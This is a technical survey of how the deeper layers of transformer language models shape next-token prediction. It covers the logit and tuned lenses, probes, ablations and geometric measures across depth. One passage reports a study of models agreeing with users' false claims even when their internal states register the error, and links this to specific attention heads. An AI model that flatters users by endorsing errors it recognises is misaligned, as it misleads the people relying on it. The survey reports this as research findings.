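# What the deeper layers of transformers represent and how they shape the next-token prediction

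## How a transformer turns layers into a next-word prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer passes the text through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and computes its prediction from the last layer's output. Only that output has to translate into words. The earlier layers contain whatever training produced, and researchers have to find out what that is by experiment.

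### From text to probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and from then on the model keeps one running vector at every token position, called the residual stream. In the usual account, which comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example,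 has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current stream. A mask blocks access to later positions. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Each of its units, or neurons, responds to some pattern in the stream and, in proportion to the response, adds a fixed vector of its own. If h_l is the stream after layer l, then

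h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + MLP_l

In the standard design, the MLP takes as input the residual stream after attention has added its output, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. Some models give both sublayers the same input, but the sum of the layer's input and the two sublayer outputs has the same form in both designs.

After the last layer, L, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. The model then multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, which gives one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

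p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

With three candidate tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 2, the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model calculates these probabilities at every position in the text, but to generate new text it needs only the distribution at the last position. It picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

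### Two routes from a middle layer to the output

Every logit is a sum because the stream is a sum. Multiplying the final vector by the unembedding gives the same result as multiplying each layer's addition separately and adding the products. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. The token vector's term can only contribute a prediction based on the current word. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama", which often follows "Barack".

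A middle layer's term in the sum is its direct effect, which is the amount it adds to the score of a token such as "Paris", not counting any effect it has through later layers. The final normalization complicates the arithmetic slightly because it divides by the size of the whole stream, which depends on all the layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) handles this by fixing the divisor at its value from the actual run.

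A middle layer also affects the prediction indirectly. Later layers use what it added to compute their own additions, which raise or lower the score of "Paris". This influence can stay at the same position or move to later ones through attention. The stream at an earlier position can directly affect only the prediction of the word right after it, so it can influence words further along only through attention. To measure the total effect, direct and indirect, a researcher changes the layer's output and lets everything downstream recompute.

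The two kinds of effect can differ greatly in size. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, so the other dimensions can hold content that barely affects any word's score. Such content stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. A concept can therefore be strong in the middle of the model but absent from the output because a later layer erased it, because it remains in dimensions that the unembedding doesn't use, or because later layers have already read it and used it.

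### Why training rewards more than the next word

Training has a narrow objective, which is to reduce the sum of the losses at all positions by adjusting the weights. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. One might expect each position to hold only what helps predict its own next token.

Later positions read from earlier ones through attention, so part of the training signal from the loss at position 50 flows back to the computation at position 10. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses the term pre-caching for cases where this leads the model to compute something at position 10 that is of no use there but helps at later positions. The paper contrasts this with a simpler possibility, breadcrumbs, in which the information that helps with the present token also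 happens to help with later ones.

To tell the two apart, they trained models with the backward signal between positions cut off, so that training could not reward preparation. On an artificial task built to require preparation, these models did little better than always answering zero, while normal ones nearly solved it. On ordinary text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 without the signal, against 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions. So most of what later positions gained from earlier ones came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, but the largest they tested had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

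Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much wider gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, 2.53 against 3.29, so the size of the effect depends on the setup. They also identify another source of apparently useless information. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at some positions also runs at positions where it doesn't.

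Rofin and colleagues' clearest evidence about depth comes from a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented all the squares on the board, but it represented those that affect which moves are legal next more accurately, and the difference grew in deeper layers. They think the deepest layers are probably tied more closely to the immediate prediction. They also studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that the features that mattered most for later predictions, relative to the next one, contributed less than other features to a readout trained to guess upcoming tokens. Being able to read a future word from the residual stream is therefore weak evidence that the model prepared it for later use.

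### The tools

Most of the experiments on this subject combine a handful of techniques.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to recover a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the residual stream at a given layer. Researchers also translate the stream into tokens from the model's vocabulary. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an earlier layer, while the Jacobian lens first estimates how that layer affects later output on average.

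A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations (the numbers inside it on a given input) as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a feature, and many features match a recognizable concept. The sum never reproduces the activations exactly.

Ablation means removing a layer, an attention head or a single direction in the residual stream and observing what changes. The researcher can replace the activation with zeros, its average value, or its value on some other text. Zeros are the crudest choice, since they can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

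A swap exchanges one concept for another. The researcher measures how much of each concept's vector is in the activation, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when the researchers swapped the Soccer vector for the Rugby vector, it answered "Rugby".

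KL divergence measures how far such an intervention moves the next-token distribution. For an original distribution P and a changed distribution Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P × ln(P/Q), measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical. A shift from even odds between two words to 72% and 28% gives a KL divergence of about 0.11 nats.

### What each kind of evidence can show

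A probe can read information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't need it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets correctly. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could recover the nesting depth fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), but removing the directions it used did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from the closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link.

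The same gap shows up in full-size language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe at about 48% depth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Of the 200 sparse autoencoder features that the probe weighted most, only 22 were also among the 200 that the model's True/False answer was most sensitive to. Ablating features on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Ablating the shared features changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats on average, so a low KL divergence does not mean that the answer stayed the same. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3 14B, where the relation between a concept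 and its parent category was often readable but gave only weak control over the words the model produced.

A failed readout also doesn't prove that the model isn't using the information. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that changed the answer when transplanted from another image, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but transplanting those activations had no effect.

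Ablation tests need careful interpretation. If performance collapses, the model was relying on the missing part, unless the removal simply broke the model. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer often increased its own contribution and partly compensated for the missing one. Because of this effect, which they named the Hydra effect, a part can contribute to the output and still look dispensable. Similar caution applies to the bracket models, because further tests by Sharma and colleagues suggested that attention does make some use of the nesting information that the model could apparently do without.

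Edits give the best evidence that a model uses a representation, because researchers can predict a particular new output and not just damage. Lincroft and colleagues show a simple case with whole activations. A model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but when they paste in an intermediate activation from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it answers "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for that activation, so the readout alone would have given a slightly wrong idea of the activation's effect. Edits show what later layers can do with a representation once someone has inserted it, but ablation is needed to test whether those layers depend on it in normal operation.

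### From meaning to wording?

Models differ in their number of layers, so depth is easier to compare as a percentage. Layer 16 of 32, for example, is at 50% depth. Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers and number them from 0 to 100, about four points apart. The middle layers run from about a third of the depth to shortly before the end, and the final layers are the last few.

One view is that the middle layers work with what the text is about and what follows from it, and the final layers turn the result into a specific next token. Gurnee and colleagues describe this shift in Claude models, with abstract concepts giving way to the imminent output near the end. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, looked for the turning points in eight open models and divided the layers into three phases, covering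 on average the first 20%, the next 59% and the last 21% of depth. The last phase took up nearly the same number of layers in shallow and deep models, so its share shrinks as models get deeper, and layers at 80% depth in two different models may be at different stages.

In their results, a trained readout already ranked the model's eventual top token first at about a fifth of positions after the very first layers. If candidate words are present from the start, the middle layers may be choosing among them as much as working out a meaning to put into words later. Where the shift from meaning to wording appears, and whether it is a change in content or only in what a given method can read, depends a good deal on the method used.

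## Reading intermediate layers as if they were the output

The simplest way to look for that shift is to take the residual stream from a middle layer and read it as if the model had stopped there. The method dates from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who named it the logit lens. For the stream h_l after layer l, it computes

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

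Reading an intermediate layer this way applies the model's own output formula to h_l instead of the final h_L, so it needs no training. The result includes the direct effects of the layers up to l and treats everything later layers would add as zero. Doing this at every layer gives a series of next-token distributions, called the prediction trajectory, which ends in the model's real output.

### A three-token example

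As an example, a model with three layers and a vocabulary of three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "the", has to complete "The capital of France is". The three logits start at zero, and because the example ignores normalization, each layer's contributions are added directly to them.

| After layer | This layer adds (Paris, Rome, the) | Logits so far | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5, +0.5, +1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.45 |
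| 2 | +2, +1, 0 | 2.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 |
| 3 | +1.5, −1, −1 | 4, 0.5, 0 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 |

The first layer favors "the". The second raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", with a larger increase for "Paris", and doesn't change the logit of "the". The third raises the logit of "Paris" again and lowers the other two.

Probabilities alone can mislead about what each layer contributes. The second layer raised Rome's logit, but Rome's probability fell from 0.27 to 0.23 because Paris's logit rose more. The KL divergence D(P‖Q), where P is the final distribution and Q is the readout, is 1.07 nats after the first layer and 0.30 after the second.

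### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Nostalgebraist tried the lens on a 48-layer GPT-2. By the middle layers, the model's final top choice usually already ranked high. Early predictions were often wrong but sensible. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", an early readout continued with "oreceptor" and a later one with "oregressive". The word the model had just read almost never appeared in the readout, even after the first layer.

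This method isn't guaranteed to work. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly the same output, and still produce nonsense when its intermediate layers are read through the lens. GPT-2 probably avoids this because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and because its training penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones.

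The logit lens fails on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before about two-thirds of the depth. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

They also found that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability over a lot of text as the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. So a token may rank high under the logit lens because the lens favors it at that layer whatever the text.

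Belrose and colleagues saw two likely causes. The additions of later layers are not zero on average, and the model may rely on that constant part. The way the stream represents things also drifts from layer to layer, so the unembedding may misread an earlier layer. Their tuned lens has a learned correction for each problem:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The vector b_l approximates the average of what the skipped layers would have added, and the matrix A_l translates from the layer's format into the final one. Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, minimizing the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the readout. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the correct next word, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. The correction removed most of the bias and made the readouts much better predictions.

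To check that the tuned lens reads information the model uses, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's output at 75% depth in Pythia 410M, then erased them from the model one at a time. A direction's effect on the lens closely tracked its effect on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89). This is good evidence about directions on average, but not about any single token in a readout. A lens trained to predict the model's final answer can also skip the unstated steps that lead to it.

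### How much the trajectory depends on the lens

The choice of lens changes how early a model seems to reach its answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often the logit lens and the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first in a 12-layer model. At 50% depth, the logit lens did so for 8.6% of tokens and the tuned lens for 16.2%. At 75% depth, the figures were 22.7% and 29.7%, and at full depth both were 39%.

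Trajectories also differ between models with similar final predictions. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, used the logit lens to track the probabilities of words that people had chosen to finish about 3,000 sentences. In GPT-2 these probabilities changed sharply at the last layer, while in Pythia-160M they rose gradually, although the two models' final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92. They think the difference most likely comes from the geometry of Pythia's embeddings. If so, a sudden jump at the last layer can come from a change in the format of the representation and needn't mean that the model computed its prediction late.

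The same doubt applies to experiments with early exit, which saves time by letting a model answer from an intermediate layer. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) stopped each model as soon as its intermediate logits were close enough to the final ones, which they knew in advance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers with an allowed accuracy loss of about five points. The newer Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.2%, although OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could skip 7.3%. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models have fewer redundant layers. However, they applied the unembedding without any correction, so earlier layers may have contained the answer in a form that the unembedding couldn't decode.

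### Are the first guesses just common words?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to track how predictions change across the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They ran the models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and sorted each layer's top guess by how common the token is. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common rose from about 10% of top guesses to roughly 40%.

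Across the models, later layers replaced about 60 to 80% of the early guesses. In Pythia-6.9B, they replaced around 80% of the first layer's common-token guesses and almost all of its rare ones. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining. Early layers have little context available, so their best guess is a common word, which later layers replace with one that fits the context.

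It is less clear whether the guesses come from the model or from the lens. The plain logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers. But the tuned lens is trained to match the final distribution. If the stream contained nothing useful, the lens would do best by predicting average word frequencies, and the bias b_l alone could produce those.

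They tested for this kind of bias by retraining the lens with "the" weighted a thousandth as much in the loss. It was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, which is some evidence against a bias, though for only one word. They also argue that a biased lens would favor common words at every layer, but it wouldn't have to, because later layers give it more information. The safer conclusion is that early layers contain little that a linear readout can use to make better guesses than common words.

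Different kinds of token settle at different depths. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at about 16% depth on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at around 60%. Some of this follows from the frequency pattern, since a lens that repeatedly predicts "the" in early layers will be right early whenever the answer is "the". But function words also settled earlier when Gupta and colleagues measured the depth after which the token remained the top prediction.

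When a factual answer spans several tokens, the first token becomes the top prediction at the deepest layer. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about 84% depth, the second at 63% and the third at 38%. The later tokens are easier because the beginning of the answer is already in the context. Single-token answers became the top prediction at about 47% depth, earlier than the first token of a longer answer. This last difference disappeared when the answers were wrong.

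On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and their order changed in the second half until one settled in first place. Gupta and colleagues checked this without a lens by taking the activation from a sentiment question and pasting it into an MMLU question at the same layer. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The tuned lens had located this change at about the right depth in three of the models, but not in Llama 3 8B, where near misses such as "neutral" and lowercase letters crowded the top ranks.

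### Correct answers that disappear

Later layers sometimes overturn correct guesses. *Darkness Visible* applied the tuned lens to a 12-layer model and found that it ranked the correct token first at some layer for 47% of tokens, while the model's final output did so for only 39%. So at least 8% of tokens were predicted correctly at some layer but incorrectly at the end. Many of these could be lucky early guesses of common words, so cases where a model works out the answer and then outputs a different one are more interesting.

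Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, produced such cases on purpose. They showed models a series of examples that were all mislabeled, such as positive sentences marked negative, and then asked for the label of a new item. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, accuracy after mislabeled examples was similar to accuracy after correctly labeled ones through about the first half of the layers, then fell below it.

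Across 14 datasets, GPT-J chose the true label 37% of the time when the examples in its prompt had wrong labels. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed all layers after 57% of the model's depth, this rose to 48%. With correctly labeled examples, the same change lowered accuracy by less than two points. Zeroing only the attention heads in those layers also gave 48%, while zeroing only the MLPs gave 38%, so the improvement came from removing attention. They traced much of the effect to heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between wrongly and correctly labeled examples.

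Removing late layers helped much less in two other models, by about three points in GPT2-XL and one in GPT-NeoX. "Overthinking" is also a loaded name, since another wrong label is arguably the right continuation of a prompt with dozens of consistently wrong ones. Still, the pattern doesn't depend on the logit lens, because Belrose and colleagues also found it with the tuned lens in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens doesn't work.

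More recent studies find something similar without misleading examples. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks at Qwen and LLaMA models that miscount the characters in a word. Probes could recover the right count from inside the models, but the final layer favored an answer based on a simpler rule. It raised that answer's probability by an average of about 30% in Qwen and 7% in LLaMA, though the results varied a lot between samples.

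A user's false belief can have the same effect as a false example. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that largely the same attention heads respond to a false statement whether the model is judging it or a user is asserting it. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised how often it agreed with users' errors from 28 to 81%, but hardly changed its accuracy at judging facts (69 and 70%). The heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with an error more than they help it recognize one.

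The logit lens results were less consistent. In Gemma-2-2B, the signal peaked in the middle layers at 127% above its final level, but Llama-3.1-70B showed no such excess. Yet in the closely related Llama-3.3-70B, removing the relevant direction from the residual stream still raised agreement by 27 points. A large model can therefore use such a signal without showing the rise and fall that the lens finds in small ones. Pandey thinks this is because larger models spread the signal over more components.

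In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) measured how often answers to ordinary factual questions are lost. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and collected the questions for which the first token of the right answer did not rank highest in the output. They counted the right answer as readable if its best score between 40 and 90% depth beat the best scores of up to eight wrong answers to the same type of question. By this standard, the right answer was readable in 23 to 42% of failures with the logit lens, 33 to 43% with a tuned lens and 27 to 31% with a trained probe, depending on the model.

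With eight competitors, chance would give about 11%, and a control probe trained on random labels got 10 to 15%. Lost answers therefore occur in a minority of failures, but it is hard to say which ones, because the three methods often picked out different questions. All three agreed on only 10 to 16% of the failures.

### When a readable token matters

When a model fails, a readable right answer in its intermediate layers does not necessarily mean that it nearly gave that answer. Ruscio and Thompson tested this by editing the final vector in failed cases, setting its component along the right token's unembedding direction to the level typical of successful answers. This made the right token the top prediction in 83 to 92% of failures, while a random edit of the same size almost never did. The edit worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often for readable answers than for unreadable ones that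 had started equally far behind, though the difference was clear in only five of the eight models. Even with the first token fixed, the full answer was correct in just 30 to 38% of cases.

They also removed the right token's direction at the layer where it was most readable. The token's final lead over its strongest competitor fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, compared with less than 0.1 when they removed a random direction. So a readable answer does contribute to the final score. But part of the drop is just the loss of what that component would have added to the score directly. The test doesn't show how much later layers used the component, and Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a readable token as a belief.

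A logit-lens reading is still better evidence than a probe's. Halawi and colleagues argue that a probe can find almost any direction that correlates with the answer, while the logit lens only finds content along directions that the model will later turn into words. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives an example from Minerva-7B. A linear probe detected false statements best at 32% depth, but removing the probe's direction changed the output in only three cases, the same number as in a control with an unrelated token. Interventions worked about as well with directions from the logit lens as with those from the more elaborate Jacobian lens.

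Even so, the model may overwrite what the lens reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* describes this in image models that count objects. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count with about 90% accuracy from the position that produces the answer, but replacing that position's activation with one from another image changed the answer only when done in the final layers. In between, attention was probably still bringing in information from the rest of the image, which would overwrite the transplanted activation. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the logit lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly, also intervenes on the activations it reads.

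### Content the lens cannot read

The opposite error is to assume that a layer holds no information because the lens can't read it. In an example from the first blog post, GPT-2 read a text that used the word "plasma" once and had to predict it again after "Other times, when people say". In the readout at that position, "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers, where it rose to first. The model must have kept some trace of the word to copy it, but the lens didn't show it there. Nostalgebraist later found that "plasma" remained unusually visible at its earlier position, where attention could retrieve it, which a readout from the last position alone would miss.

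The gap can be large for images. Many models that accept images convert each patch of the image into a vector and feed it into an ordinary language model as if it were a token. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these vectors correspond to anything in language. It compares them with the vectors that the same language model produces for words in about 3 million image captions, rather than with the unembedding. For example, the vector for a patch showing part of a tower might be closest to the vector for "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

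Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the nearest words fitted the image, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human raters. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers they studied, 68% of patches had a fitting description, compared with 24% under the logit lens. For most models the logit lens did badly in the early layers and much better in the later ones, so someone using it alone would have concluded that meaning emerges late. With the new method, most patches were interpretable from the first layers. They also found that patches in the first layers most resembled word vectors from later layers, for example layers 8 to 16. The image vectors seem to enter the model in a form that text reaches only after several layers, and the unembedding is a poor match for that form.

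## Measuring the shape and content of hidden states across depth

A layer can hold content in a form that the unembedding cannot decode, so some researchers measure the activations without translating them into words. They run thousands of texts through a model, record the residual stream at one position (usually the last) after every layer, and treat each text's vector as a point. Then they compare how the points are arranged at different depths.

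### How many dimensions the activations fill

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent quantities needed to describe the set locally. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to locate any spot on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. A common estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances r_1 and r_2 from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors:

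d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r_2 / r_1))

With more dimensions, the volume around a point grows faster with distance, so the point's two nearest neighbors lie at more similar distances from it. If the second neighbor is typically 5% farther away than the first, the estimated dimension is about 20.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied a refined version of this method to five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. The estimates were only in the tens. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, they rose to a peak that began at about 20% depth and was mostly over by 63%. In OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about 53% to 72%. The peaks were much lower when the words of the text were shuffled, and untrained models had no peak.

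Probes gave some idea of what changes around the peak. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words, detecting incoherent sentences and classifying sentiment came close to its maximum there. From about the start of the peak, sentence length became harder to recover. The particular words of the input became harder to recover in the early layers but easier again after the peak, which Cheng and colleagues think is because the model is preparing its output. This fits the idea of a shift from meaning to wording, but the wording did not replace the abstract content, since accuracy on the syntactic and semantic tests stayed high through the last layer.

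Other studies find the same hump. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports it in many open models, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also reports a second peak in the later layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found a maximum of 19 to 22 dimensions in six smaller models, whether the residual stream had 768 or 2,048 numbers per position.

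These curves probably don't show the true intrinsic dimension. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note that a network layer can stretch the distance between two inputs only by a limited factor, and they prove that a map with this property cannot raise the dimension. Yet the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B do rise, especially in the early layers. The estimators also greatly underestimate high dimensions, and their error varies between layers, so even comparisons between layers are unreliable.

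The proof applies most clearly to a layer's whole input. The vector at the last position could gain dimensions from one layer to the next, because attention also brings in content from earlier positions. Still, an estimated dimension of 20 does not mean there are 20 features. The hump is a reproducible pattern in the spacing of neighboring points in trained models, but interpreting it requires other evidence, such as the probes.

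### Why entropy falls where dimension rises

Another popular measure seems to show the opposite. Representation entropy describes how evenly the vectors of all the tokens in one text spread over different directions. If p_j is the share of their total squared length that lies along direction j, then

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

Ten equally used directions give an entropy of 2.3 nats. If one direction has 99% of the total and the other nine share the rest, the entropy is about 0.08 nats.

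Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of Pythia models, and more so in larger ones. They interpret the drop as compression, with the model filtering out unneeded detail. BERT, which reads text in both directions and learns to fill in missing words, showed little of this drop.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced most of the drop to a single token. In many models, the vector of the first token, often a marker for the start of the text, grows to a thousand or more times its earlier length. If it is a thousand times longer than each of 100 other vectors, its squared length is 10,000 times the sum of theirs. At least 99.99% of the total squared length then lies along one direction, so the entropy must be close to zero, whatever the other tokens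 contain.

To test this, they stopped the first layer's MLP in Llama 3 8B from adding to the first token's vector. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The edit also stopped most heads in the model's middle layers from putting much of their weight on the first token, as they normally do. Because that token contributes almost nothing, heads that put much of their weight on it move little information between positions.

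Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that models mix information between tokens in the first 20% of depth, compress it until about 85%, and refine the output after that. The evidence for reduced mixing is fairly direct, but the evidence for compression is weaker because the first token's oversized vector explains the low entropy. This explanation also resolves the apparent conflict with intrinsic dimension, which compares the last tokens of many different texts and is unaffected by the length of the first token's vector.

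### The middle layers' advantage on other tasks

Middle layers often produce better representations than the last layer for purposes other than generating text. Skean and colleagues used each layer's activations as summaries of a text and tested them on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking them by relevance. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The best one, often near 50% depth, beat the last layer by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Choosing the best of many layers inflates this advantage a little, but probably not by 16 points.

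Their explanation is that the last layer is too specialized in predicting the next token, while middle layers have discarded superficial detail and kept what the text is about. Image models partly support this. Accuracy at recognizing objects peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, but rose through the last layer in four image models with other training objectives. However, two of those four learn by filling in missing patches, much as BERT fills in missing words, and BERT does have the middle-layer advantage. So the training objective can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the drop in entropy, which BERT largely lacks.

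The advantage is probably compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that semantic content remains readable to the end, because the two methods use the vectors differently. A trained probe can pick out the relevant directions even when they make up a small part of the vector. Grouping texts by similarity uses the distances between whole vectors, so it works badly once output-related content makes up most of them. If so, the abstract content is still present in the last layers but less prominent.

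### Three phases in the directions that predict the output

Lombardo and colleagues measured geometry that relates more directly to the prediction. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they kept the directions on which the lens's correction matrix acts most strongly, mainly the top 5, 10 or 15%, and compared them with the next layer's. The score is the average cosine of the angles between the two sets, where 1 means they span the same space and 0 means they are perpendicular.

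Similarity rises until about 20% depth, stays high until about 79%, and then falls. These turning points separate the three phases.

- **First phase:** The stream spreads over more and more directions. By the end of it, the trained lens ranks the model's eventual top token first at about 35% of positions.
- **Second phase:** The important directions are stable, and the lens's figure rises to about 56%. The plain logit lens manages only 3 to 10%.
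- **Third phase:** Layers add vectors up to ten times larger than before, concentrated in fewer directions, and the logit lens rises to between 30 and 50%.

If the trained lens is accurate, much of the choice between candidate words happens before the unembedding can decode the result. Each extra layer lengthened the second phase by 0.89 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo2.

The procedure looks for one turning point in each half of the model, so it would find two boundaries in any smooth, hump-shaped curve. Better evidence for the boundaries is that they hardly moved when Lombardo and colleagues varied the share of directions they kept from 1 to 50%. But the boundaries describe the corrections a lens needs, and the study did not intervene on the models to test whether the phases have different functions.

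### Direction and length

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, edited the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models processed 144 questions of the form "Four months from January is". They tried two kinds of edit at each layer. The first changed the vector at the position of the input month. For example, to change "January" to "February", they added the average vector for "February" minus the average for "January". The second changed the vector at the last position from the average for prompts that the model answers with one month to the average for prompts that it answers with another. They measured how far each edit shifted the logits from the old answer to the new one.

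Input edits worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and output edits in the last third, with a sharp switch in between. The pattern was the same for questions about weekdays and clock times. After the switch, changing the word "January" had little effect, presumably because later positions already contained the relevant information from it.

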